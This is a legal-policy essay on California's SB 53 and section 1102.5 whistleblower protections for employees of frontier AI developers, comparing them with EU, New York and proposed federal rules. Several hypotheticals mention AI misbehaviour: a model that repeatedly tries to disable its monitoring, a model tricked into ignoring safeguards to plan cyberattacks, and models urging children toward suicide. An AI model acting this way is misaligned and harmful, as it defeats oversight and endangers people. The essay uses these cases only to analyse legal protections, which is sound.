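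In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, explains when one jurisdiction can set a standard for everyone. She applies the idea to the European Union, whose influence on companies worldwide she calls the *Brussels effect*. The jurisdiction needs a large market, regulators who can enforce its rules, and the political will to make strict ones. It also has to regulate something that cannot move away, because a company can escape a rule by moving its capital but cannot move its customers. Finally, the company must find it impractical or too expensive to follow different rules in different places, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

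A company's conduct can be non-divisible across markets for economic, legal or technical reasons. Dow Chemical announced that all its products would meet the EU's chemical rules, wherever it sold them. Bradford attributes such decisions to the cost of running separate production lines. American regulators had approved General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell before the EU blocked it in 2001. The EU's decision stopped the merger everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google found it technically difficult to treat European data separately, so it had to adjust its operations worldwide.

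Bradford's reasoning extends easily to AI models, although none of the examples involve them. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to build a separate one for California. Suppose the state allowed the sale of a model only if its developer had first tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would test its one model, and customers outside California would get the tested model too. A warning label or an age limit would probably not spread, because the developer could apply it only to Californian users.

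Employment rules do not spread this way either. Bradford describes labour markets as divisible, because a company can easily follow one set of rules on pay and hours in Europe and another at home. Similarly, a developer can obey section 1102.5 in San Francisco and treat whistleblowers worse where the law is weaker.

Sales rules also reach developers that employ nobody in California. Bommasani and colleagues name eight developers of frontier models as of March 2025, three of which (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent) are Chinese. California's whistleblower law does not protect an engineer in Hangzhou, but the state can set conditions on any sales her employer makes in Los Angeles.

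A state's conditions on sales can include standards of conduct, such as a required test, security measure or delay before release. A company could comply with section 1102.5, however, by not retaliating against an employee who reports a dangerous model, and still release the model.

There is good evidence that strict standards spread for cars, but weaker evidence elsewhere. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* finds that developing countries tend to have stricter emission standards if they export cars and parts to countries with strict standards. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined the cost of controlling all kinds of pollution in each US state from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played a minor role at best. Cars may be an unusual case because Congress had given California a special power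 over their emissions. Even for cars, Bradford notes that manufacturers now use different technologies to suit different national and regional limits. A California rule on AI would probably spread only if it concerned something that developers cannot vary from place to place.

### What the Constitution allows

California's power to regulate employment within its borders is hardly in doubt. *Rethinking the Scope of State Power* (Schmitt, 2026) reads the Supreme Court's latest decision on the subject as giving states complete authority inside their borders, subject to federal law, and none outside them. A law that forbids a company to fire an engineer in San Francisco is well within that authority.

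State rules on sales used to be more open to legal challenge. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that this limits what states may do even when Congress has not acted. This limit, called the *dormant Commerce Clause*, mainly forbids states from favouring their own businesses over those of other states. Some companies argued that it also forbade state laws with large effects outside the state.

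The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) largely ended that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs, or their offspring, confined so tightly that they could not turn around. The state imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall on producers elsewhere. The producers estimated that complying would raise costs on the farm by 9.2%, according to the opinion as edited by Barnett and Blackman (2023). They asked the Court for an "almost per se" rule, a nearly automatic ban, against state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. All nine justices refused, according to NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023).

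The decision strengthens market-access leverage considerably. A company that chooses to sell in a state must normally obey that state's laws, including laws about how it made the product elsewhere. If California can set conditions on how farmers in another state house pigs whose meat is sold in California, it can probably set conditions on how a developer in London tests a model sold in Los Angeles. The decision also strengthens workforce leverage a little, because a developer could not defeat a whistleblower law just by showing that a report made in San Francisco had changed a model used in Texas.

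A court may still strike down even a neutral state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, under a test named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). In the pork case, Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that no court could weigh the producers' costs against the voters' moral and health concerns. Sotomayor and Kagan thought that courts could, but that the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Denning (2023), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, concludes that the test still has a solid majority on the Court. A developer could therefore use it to challenge a Californian sales rule. The state would have an easier case than it had with pork, because preventing deaths in California is a more conventional local benefit than improving the lives of pigs in other states.

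For online services, the outcome may also depend on whether a company can tell where its users are. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of a state's internet law should depend partly on this ability. California's law is easier to defend in court if a developer can identify Californian users and follow the state's rules for them alone, but that developer can also avoid the law more easily by cutting those users off.

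In *Pike*, the Court objected to Arizona's order that companies pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state, because they could have done the work more efficiently elsewhere. California can regulate the researchers who work there, but under *Pike* it probably could not order a developer to keep them in the state.

The Court also left open what a state may do to a company that has no connection with it. *The Territoriality Principle Without a Clause*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a footnote about an Illinois securities law that the Court had declined to enforce in 1982. That law directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. The footnote contrasts it with California's law, which covered only pork that companies chose to sell there. The post criticizes the Court for not saying which part of the Constitution forbids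 laws like the one in Illinois, but the footnote seems to imply that some part does.

Schmitt, who thinks the pork decision went too far, warns that states could now use their markets to control employment elsewhere. California could ban the sale of any product unless the workers who made it had the benefits that Californian law requires. Schmitt does not discuss AI, but California could use the same method to extend whistleblower protection, by refusing to let a developer sell in the state unless it protected employees in London, New York or Beijing who reported dangers. This would largely answer the objection that employment rules do not spread.

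It would also invite a lawsuit. In 2017, a federal appeals court struck down an Indiana law on vaping liquid that regulated out-of-state factories in great detail, including their agreements with employees and contractors. Schmitt believes the pork decision eliminated the doctrine behind such rulings. He regrets this, and acknowledges that the other scholars who have examined the question support the Court. SB 53 does not attempt this kind of regulation.

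### Which hold SB 53 relies on

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) fits neither view well, because its duties do not expressly depend on staff or sales in California. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power used in training, and does not mention where the developer has its offices, where its staff work or whether any Californian can use the model. The $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer counts money earned worldwide, including by affiliated companies.

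Only one of the main duties depends on having something like a customer. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, who could be outside the United States, for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. The other main duties apply even without a release. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the form for reporting an incident must include a place to state whether it involved internal use.

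Since the act does not require a link to California, a court would probably look for one before enforcing it. A laboratory in Shenzhen with no office, employee or customer in California could argue that the state has no power to fine it for failing to publish a framework, and the footnote about Illinois would support that argument. The argument would be much weaker if the laboratory opened a research office in San Francisco or sold subscriptions to 100,000 Californians.

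Either staff or sales in California might therefore be enough for SB 53 to apply. The act would almost certainly still cover OpenAI if it stopped selling in California, because it would still be training models there. If it instead moved all its researchers to London and kept its Californian customers, the state would have a good argument that the act still applied, though the researchers would probably lose the protection of California's employment law.

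### How easily a developer could escape

Sales rules could still give California some leverage over in-house models, because most companies with a private model also sell others. The state could make permission to sell last year's model depend on how the company handles the stronger one it keeps for itself, and a company that lost that permission would lose its Californian customers.

A rule tied to sales does not reach a developer that sells nothing, such as one funded by investors until its research is finished. SB 53 also imposes few duties on such a company, because its revenue is too low for it to count as a large frontier developer, and the act's civil penalties do not apply to it. Its covered employees can still report a catastrophic risk, so California's leverage may depend almost entirely on what they are willing to say.

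Comparing the loss of 6% of revenue with the replacement of half a workforce also assumes that a developer would have to move everyone at once. It could instead keep its existing staff in San Francisco and put its next safety team in London. Over a few years, many of the people with the most to report might then be working outside California, without the company announcing that it was leaving. A developer cannot gradually escape a sales rule in this way, because it has to comply for every Californian customer it keeps.

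In Bradford's terms, researchers fall somewhere between capital and consumers. Employees with homes, children in school and partners who work nearby cannot move as easily as money, but a new hire can start in almost any city. Bradford allows an exception to her view of labour markets for companies that must concentrate production in one place. Frontier research might qualify if it depends on having many experienced people in the same city. The developers' large new offices in London suggest they think they can do at least some of this research elsewhere.

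A developer also needs a reason to leave. Bradford writes that companies have not moved in large numbers to places with lax pollution rules, though many people once feared they would. Whistleblower law gives developers even less reason to go, since it requires only a notice, a reporting channel and no retaliation against employees who complain. Nobody would move a laboratory to avoid that. The state's hold may last partly because the law requires so little. If California imposed expensive duties on every developer with a laboratory in the state, threats to leave would be more credible.

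Information also crosses borders more easily than employment rights. A higher minimum wage in San Francisco does not raise a London worker's pay, but an engineer in San Francisco may know that a safety test failed in London, because both offices work on the same model. If she reports it, the state learns about a problem that no one in the London office had a Californian right to report. The reporting channel may spread too. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) says that companies sometimes adopt high standards, including labour standards, for the sake of their reputation. A developer that has to run an anonymous channel for its Californian safety staff might open it to everyone, though employees elsewhere would not gain the right to sue under Californian law.

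Chinese laboratories are a hard case for the view that California's hold on a developer lies in its sales. Bradford notes that an EU directive on scrapping old cars had little effect on American manufacturers because they sold virtually no cars in the EU. A Chinese developer with few paying customers in California could likewise ignore the state. Bommasani and colleagues list DeepSeek's R1 among the models whose weights are broadly available. Californians can run it on their own computers without buying anything from DeepSeek, so the state would have to regulate the companies that host it instead.

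Retaliation law sets no standards of conduct, as critics object, but California could set them without relying on its market. It could directly regulate what happens in a San Francisco laboratory, just as it can regulate a factory there, even if the developer had no Californian customers. This power also depends on the laboratory staying in California, however, so a strict conduct rule would give the developer a reason to move that a whistleblower law does not.

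### Why a duty needs a witness

The Institute for Law & AI describes SB 53's whistleblower provisions as a way to enforce the law's transparency requirements. This suggests that it may be more useful to ask what a state can do through a developer's staff alone, or through its sales alone, than to ask which gives the state a stronger hold.

Suppose California had only the disclosure duties. A developer tells the Office of Emergency Services, in its quarterly summary of risks from internal use, that a private model tried to switch off its monitoring twice in testing and that engineers fixed the fault. In fact the model tried 40 times, and the fault is still there. The Office has no copy of the model, and the model has no customers who might complain, so only someone who has seen the logs can tell the state that the summary is false.

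In 2024, an engineer who had seen such logs could have written to the Attorney General, but the company owed the state no summary, so there was no false statement to report. Now the false summary is itself a violation, section 1102.5 protects her if she reports it, and the state can use the logs to prove the case.

A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation. The company may therefore be free to carry on, even if the report is accurate and the law protects the employee's job. To be sure of stopping developers in such cases, the state would need a rule on what they may do, as well as what they must disclose.

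### Where the two views disagree

The two views differ mostly about facts, such as who builds the most dangerous models. If companies with laboratories in San Francisco build them, California employment law protects many of the people who would see the danger first. A sales rule is more likely to reach companies in China or teams that American developers have set up in London.

The workforce view also depends on frontier research staying concentrated in California, or at least on enough informed people remaining there. If a developer can build an equally good team outside California, its hiring decisions could weaken the state's hold within a few years.

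Employees also have to be willing to speak. The law can protect an engineer who reports a danger, but it cannot make her report it. She may trust her managers, own valuable shares in the company or fear that no other developer will hire her. The market view does not avoid this problem, because a state that requires safety tests before a sale still has to find out whether the developer did them properly.

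Finally, the state might not act. An Attorney General who receives a well-documented report might investigate and go to court, or might lack the staff, expertise or legal authority to do anything. If the office can't act, it would make little difference to the developer whether California's hold came from its employees or its customers.

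## The dispute over how broad the protections should be

The first versions of SB 53 would probably have protected Omar, the app engineer who saw the virus results, and Diego, the contractor who tested models. Legislators narrowed the whistleblower provisions before the bill passed, mostly in one set of amendments in September 2025. Critics say the final law leaves out many of the people most likely to notice a danger. Companies and trade associations feared that broad protection would expose trade secrets and encourage complaints about risks that experts disagree about.

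### What the early versions covered

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill that would have planned a public computing cluster and protected whistleblowers, but would not have required anyone to publish a safety framework. The March text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), protected every employee of a developer that had used at least $100 million worth of computing power to train a model, along with corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks. It was poorly drafted, because it defined a contractor as a firm and its managers, which hardly describes a freelance tester like Diego.

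All these people could report a "critical risk", meaning a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, and a cyberattack counted whether or not a person had directed it. They could also report misleading statements by the developer about how it managed such risks.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, records no opposition to the bill at this stage. It includes a letter from the bill's sponsors and other groups, who argued, like the 2024 open letter, that AI was too lightly regulated for ordinary whistleblower law to cover its dangers. They added that a safety hazard in an established industry is likely to break some existing rule.

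In July, Wiener added duties to publish safety documents and report incidents. He still promised protection for "employees and contractors" in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. By then the harm had to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis for a July hearing. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 version, gives a threshold of 50 deaths and still mentions contractors.

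The Assembly amended the bill again on September 5. The second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The amendments also limited the new protections to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The bill no longer contained the words "scheme, or course of conduct", and it now counted a cyberattack only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

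Some changes broadened the protections. The threshold fell from 100 people to 50, and employees gained the right to report any violation of the act. The ban on silencing them now covered contracts as well as company policies. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, had warned that the March wording would probably miss non-disclosure agreements written for individual employees. The danger can also come from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, even one too small to count as a frontier model.

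### Who asked for the changes

No public record shows who wanted contractors removed. Wiener said at the committee's September 11 hearing that he had worked on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also said the amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders.

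When the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, tried to find out more, Wiener's spokesperson would not name the people or organisations involved. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

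Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm to their business and reputation if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. Gandhi partly sympathized, and thought that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly.

Developers therefore probably wanted the bill to protect fewer whistleblowers, but Gandhi did not say which company asked for which change, and the Governor's office may have asked for some of them. Even after the protections were narrowed, three trade associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it, and its letter to the committee listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's requirements.

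### Safety staff or everyone

Margaux Ewen, who runs the whistleblower programme at The Signals Network, told the San Francisco Public Press that the broadest possible definition of a whistleblower is always the most protective, both for the people who speak up and for those the technology affects. Her non-profit represents whistleblowers from technology companies and had supported an early draft. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, similarly objected in Tech Policy Press that the law leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and any employee whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents.

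The San Francisco Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, even a legal one. California's health care law protects patients as well as staff. Wiener had told the newspaper that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of unsafe practices that might be legal, but the federal laws already did so.

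The best defence of the limit is that informed people make better reports. The Institute for Law & AI sees it as an advantage that the employees responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to be best able to judge a risk. A recruiter who hears that a model can describe how to make a virus may not know that textbooks contain the same instructions. Investigating her report would take the state's time and could damage the company. The limit also matters less than some critics imply, because any employee can still report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5.

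This defence is a better argument for leaving out the recruiter than for leaving out Diego. Developers often hire contractors to attack a model and look for dangerous behaviour, so a contractor may know more about a particular risk than any employee does. LawAI called the March version's list of protected people "close to ideal" for this reason. In its September analysis, the committee acknowledged that outside testers and auditors had lost their protection, but gave no reason beyond the opponents' concerns.

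The law also already addressed uninformed reports by protecting only people with reasonable cause for what they believe. The recruiter would usually fail that test, but Omar might pass it because he has read the results.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan defended the whistleblower provisions at the September hearing, which she chaired. She argued that people with bad intentions would not identify themselves, so the state needed the well-meaning "individuals in these companies" to come forward. That is a good argument, but it applies to Omar as much as to Ruth, and by then the bill protected only Ruth.

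Omar may have another claim. Luskin points out that California courts allow an employee to sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, without meeting SB 53's thresholds. LawAI cautions that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether such a claim will succeed, because the outcome depends heavily on the facts and the court. Omar would have to decide whether to write to the Attorney General without knowing whether the law would protect him.

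### Fifty deaths in a single incident

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt, contrary to a common criticism. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law generally protects employees only after someone has died or been injured, unless they predict a catastrophe, and its comparison with other laws marks SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which do involve actual harm, only determines which employees are covered. When the newspaper asked Wiener, he said, correctly, that he thought the law protected reports made "before or after" the harm.

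A more serious objection concerns how large a danger must be before the law protects an employee who reports it. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said that an employee would need a crystal ball to show that a risk would cause enough damage. That overstates the problem, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it would. Luskin's comparison with other laws is more persuasive. The Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial regulation law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation without setting a minimum amount of money at stake.

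The threshold and the list of qualifying dangers also leave out some things most people would probably want the government to hear about. LawAI gives the example of a model that can explain how to build conventional explosives and use them in terrorist attacks. Such attacks might kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives are not on the list.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a model that can plan cyberattacks once a user tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. The attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents its test results. SB 53 would not cover this danger, both because the damage is under $1 billion and because a person directs the attack. An employee could report the misrepresentation with protection if it broke SB 53's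 rules on misleading statements. If the company published the results honestly and released the model anyway, she would probably have no protection.

Employers object that the standard is too vague, even with the high threshold. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, the three trade associations called the terms of the danger provision "inherently subjective". They argued that researchers try new things and often disagree about what is risky. They wanted protection limited to reports of illegality, so that everyone would know which reports counted. They also opposed rewriting whistleblower law for a single industry because they considered existing laws strong enough.

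The existing laws the associations cited do not protect employees who report dangers to the public that break no law. Section 6310 of the Labor Code protects reports of unsafe working conditions, not of dangers to the public. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of fraud, although the letter describes it as protecting reports of dangers to public health. Section 1102.5 does cover AI companies, as the associations say, but it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

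They have a better point about vagueness, but a high threshold does little to solve it, since an employee still has to estimate the size of the harm. According to the committee's July analysis, the threshold is meant to capture "only the most dire situations", and it probably does reduce the number of reports. It hardly matters for an engineered virus, since an outbreak that killed anyone could easily kill more than 50 people, but it matters more for something like a chemical weapon, which might kill 30.

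The "single incident" condition has received less attention, but the change in its wording could decide a case. Suppose a model helps a group make a nerve agent, and the group releases it in six cities on different days, killing ten people in each. The July version would have treated the attacks as one scheme. Under the final version, the developer could argue that they were six separate incidents, each too small to qualify. In its second analysis, the committee says only that the amendments narrowed and refined various definitions.

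Deaths that happen one at a time are even harder to fit into the definition. At the hearing, Wiener mentioned that models had tried to get children to kill themselves, and said this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". Such deaths almost certainly fall outside the definitions, however many there are, because each would be a separate incident.

The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that lawful activity can be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The San Francisco Public Press notes that in July 2025 the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. California could do little about a lawful military project even if an employee reported it, but a federal authority could do much more. SB 53 lets covered employees report other dangers to a federal authority.

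### Secrets and public disclosure

Neither of California's statutes protects an employee who goes to a journalist. The 2024 open letter asked companies not to punish such disclosures once other channels had failed.

LawAI explains why a legislature might refuse to protect every disclosure about frontier models. Under such a law, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights or training methods by hiring one person with access to them, so developers would have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

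These are strong reasons not to protect every disclosure to the press, but much weaker reasons to exclude contractors. A contractor who writes to the Attorney General reveals no more than an employee who sends the same letter. LawAI suggests that if developers are worried about their secrets, the law could still cover contractors but protect only reports to a government office or hotline that can handle them securely.

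California already has some of these safeguards. SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from the state's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. They must also keep a hotline caller's identity and information confidential during the first review of the call.

The trade associations doubt that the state can keep such material safe. Their letter warned that cybercriminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the summaries developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The same people would want whistleblowers' documents, and protecting more whistleblowers would give the state more documents to guard. But a secure system for receiving reports would reduce that risk without silencing people who have evidence of a danger.

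A ban on going public is also a problem when officials do nothing. If Ruth reports the weak security and the Attorney General ignores her, she can try a federal authority, but after that she has no further options under SB 53.

### Europe, Congress and New York

Other legislatures have defined the scope of these protections differently. The table compares California's two statutes with the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, a bill in Congress called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and section 740 of New York's Labor Law.

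| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, dangers from catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with authority to investigate |
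| EU directive, as applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, relatives who work in the same field | Violations of the AI Act | Employer, public authorities, the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations of law, security vulnerabilities, substantial and specific dangers | Employer, government officials |
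| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Employer, public bodies |

The European directive protects the widest range of people, including relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 does not cover relatives, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks this omission matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Section 1102.5 protects some relatives, but only when the original report concerned a violation of law.

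The directive also allows some disclosures to the public. An employee can usually go to the press if she has reported a violation to the authorities and they have not acted appropriately in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Such a rule would answer much of the 2024 letter's complaint without protecting someone who simply hands a rival the company's secrets.

The European rule is narrower than SB 53 in one respect, though, because it protects reports of violations but not reports of dangers that break no law. This difference is smaller than it looks, since the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who reports that her company ignored such a risk may well be reporting a violation.

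The federal bill would close most of the gaps that critics see in SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with a bipartisan group of senators. As Bullock and Arnold describe it, the bill protects reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It does not require a minimum number of deaths. It also covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model, and it makes contracts that waive these rights unenforceable. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would also void agreements to send these disputes to private arbitration, which SB 53 permits.

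Like SB 53, the bill does not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, so Frank would still have no protection if he sent the virus results to a private group. Bullock and Arnold expected the bill not to cover fears of highly speculative harms either. In June 2025 they reported no substantial resistance from industry, but the bill was still only a proposal in October, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it since. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

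New York already has a broad whistleblower law, Section 740, that applies to every industry. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors and protects reports of a danger of significant harm to even one person. Employees generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. SB 53 lets employees go straight to the Attorney General.

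An earlier version of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, included separate protections for employees and contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing law, rather than the act, to protect AI employees, and that OpenAI and an investor-backed political group had lobbied Hochul to bring the act closer to SB 53.

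New York therefore protects more people than California does, even though it has no whistleblower rules specific to AI. Because its law is general, it also avoids the trade associations' objection to singling out one industry, though they might like a general law even less. If Omar and Diego worked in New York, section 740 would probably protect both of them, provided they raised their concerns with the company first. A developer that hires in New York instead of San Francisco gives more of its workers the right to report a danger that breaks no law.

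## Which employees California law reaches

California's Section 1102.5 and the whistleblower sections of SB 53 both protect Ruth, who tests models for biological risks in San Francisco. If the same company employed her in Seattle, London or Texas, she might have no protection under either, even if she did the same work and reported the same danger. These provisions do not specify where an employee has to work, so courts have to decide how strong her connection to California must be.

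### How courts decide whether a job is Californian

California courts presume that the legislature intends its laws to apply only inside the state unless a statute indicates otherwise. This *presumption against extraterritoriality* rests on the idea that legislators usually have local problems in mind, and it avoids accidental conflicts with other states' laws. It gives little guidance when a job is done partly inside the state and partly outside.

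In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corporation* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the full days and weeks that three nonresident instructors worked in California. The instructors trained Oracle's customers. Two lived in Colorado and one in Arizona, and they worked mainly in their home states, but between 2001 and 2004 they also worked 74, 110 and 20 days in California. The court reasoned that excluding nonresidents would give employers an incentive to bring in unprotected workers from other states.

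The instructors also used California's unfair competition law to claim overtime for weeks they had worked outside the state, pointing out that Oracle had decided at its headquarters in Redwood Shores, California, not to pay them overtime. The court rejected this claim because a mistaken pay policy is not unlawful in itself. The employer breaks the law when it fails to pay, and nothing showed that the failure to pay had occurred in California. Retaliation may be different, since the decision to punish someone can itself be the unlawful act.

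Nine years later, the same court considered claims for payslips that met California's rules, brought by pilots and flight attendants who lived in California but worked mostly in the air outside it. *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc* (Kruger, 2020) held that the payslip law covers employees who do most of their work in California. It also covers employees who do not work mainly in any one state, if they do some work in California and start from a base there. The employee's home address and the employer's location are irrelevant.

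Kruger limited this test to payslips. For every other employment law, courts must decide which connections to California are enough, and the answer may differ for minimum wages, equal pay or harassment. Mayer Brown's *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines* (2026) describes a 1996 case in which a California appeal court had already treated harassment differently, looking at where it occurred and whether anyone at the company's California headquarters had taken part in it or approved it. Galbraith's *It Ends With Us* (2026) warns that employers could be liable under the state's anti-discrimination act even if a remote employee never works in California.

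### Retaliation against people who work elsewhere

The employee lost in the whistleblower case most similar to one that a worker at an AI developer's foreign office might bring. Tayo Daramola worked remotely from Montreal for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary, where he managed the rollout of software for college bookstores in Texas, Utah and Washington. According to FindLaw's *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc*, he came to believe that Oracle was defrauding the customers, and reported this to Oracle America and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Oracle then removed him as project manager, and a supervisor at Oracle America lowered his performance rating. Daramola resigned and sued under two federal whistleblower laws and California's section 1102.5. The trial court dismissed both the federal and California claims because his principal worksite was in Canada.

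A federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2024. Daramola had American supervisors and customers and used servers in California, but his employer, his home and the law governing his contract were Canadian. The court framed the appeal as a question about the federal laws. However, Oncidi's (2024) *Daramola v. Oracle Am., Inc* summarises the ruling as covering California's statute too.

In July 2026, a California court put more weight on the employer's conduct in *Saberin v. Alation*. Pejman Saberin worked from Utah for a software company headquartered in California. Police in Florida arrested him, and the company fired him. The criminal case was later dismissed. Saberin relied on two California laws that limit how employers may use arrests that do not lead to convictions. As Mayer Brown explains, the court held that these laws protect a worker outside California only if the employer's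 unlawful conduct has a sufficient connection to the state. Two executives were in Illinois when they decided to fire him. One of them normally worked from home in California, but the court did not think that was enough.

Saberin lost, but the court's reasoning could help other employees. Holland & Hart's *Good News for California Employers with Out-of-State Remote Workers* notes that California law may protect someone in another state if the employer acts unlawfully in California. Suppose an executive in San Francisco decides to fire a researcher in Utah for writing to the Attorney General. The decision is the unlawful act, and it happens in California. By the same reasoning, a company could easily avoid California law by having the executive make the decision on a trip to Illinois.

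Mayer Brown cautions that whistleblower laws may have a different reach from the laws in *Saberin*. There is a decent argument for a broad reach, because a whistleblower's report helps the state enforce its other laws, whereas a payslip mainly helps an employee check her own pay. A report that a San Francisco company has violated SB 53 is just as useful if it comes from an employee in Texas. But a court would also have to weigh the presumption against extraterritorial application and Texas's own interest in regulating jobs done there.

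### What a contract can change

California's whistleblower law covers some employees whose employment contracts are not under California law and excludes some whose contracts are. The Institute for Law & AI writes that the law governs only employees with California-law contracts. This is inaccurate as a legal test but a reasonable rule of thumb, because people who work in California usually have such contracts.

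Saberin lost even though he had signed an agreement choosing California law. The court held that this choice included California's presumption against applying its statutes outside the state. In *Sullivan*, the court treated the law governing the instructors' contracts as irrelevant because nobody can sign away the right to overtime, a rule explicit in the overtime statute. Section 1102.5 has no such explicit rule, but a court would probably refuse to let an employer opt out of a law that protects the public as well as the employee. The contract can still be evidence of where a job is based, as it was for Daramola's federal claims.

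An employee in California may also have a contract that requires her to sue elsewhere. Rachel Verdugo's contract with Alliantgroup required every dispute to be heard in Harris County, Texas, under Texas law. When she sued in California over her pay, the trial court put her case on hold. Justia's *Verdugo v. Alliantgroup* reports that the Court of Appeal reversed that order and let her case proceed in California, because enforcing the clauses would have violated the state's public policy on pay.

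Section 925 of the Labor Code makes this easier for employees who primarily live and work in California and whose contracts date from 2017 or later. An employer may not require them, as a condition of employment, to take a claim that arises in California to another state or to give up the protection of California law for that claim. An employee can void a clause that does either, and the dispute then stays in California under California law. The court may also order the employer to pay her legal fees for enforcing this right.

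The section does not apply if the employee had her own lawyer negotiate where disputes are heard or which law governs them. A researcher considering an offer worth millions of dollars might hire one. If her lawyer negotiates the whole contract, including a clause that chooses Delaware, she may lose a right that her lower-paid colleagues keep, though a careful lawyer would get the clause removed. The exception should not apply if the lawyer negotiated only her shares, but the company might argue that it does.

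A researcher who falls within the exception could still argue, as Verdugo did, that the clause violates California's public policy. But her employer might sue first in the other state, where judges don't have to share California's view. Courts already reach conflicting results on such clauses in non-compete disputes.

### What arbitration does to a retaliation claim

Some contracts send retaliation claims to arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce most of these agreements, and California has had little success in limiting them. Proskauer describes an opinion in which a California appeal judge said the U.S. Supreme Court had rebuked the state six times in 37 years for disfavouring arbitration. Employers can also opt into the federal act. JD Supra's *California Court Upholds Federal Arbitration Act Election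 in Employment Arbitration Agreements* reports a ruling that the act applied because the agreement chose it, even without proof that the business involved interstate commerce.

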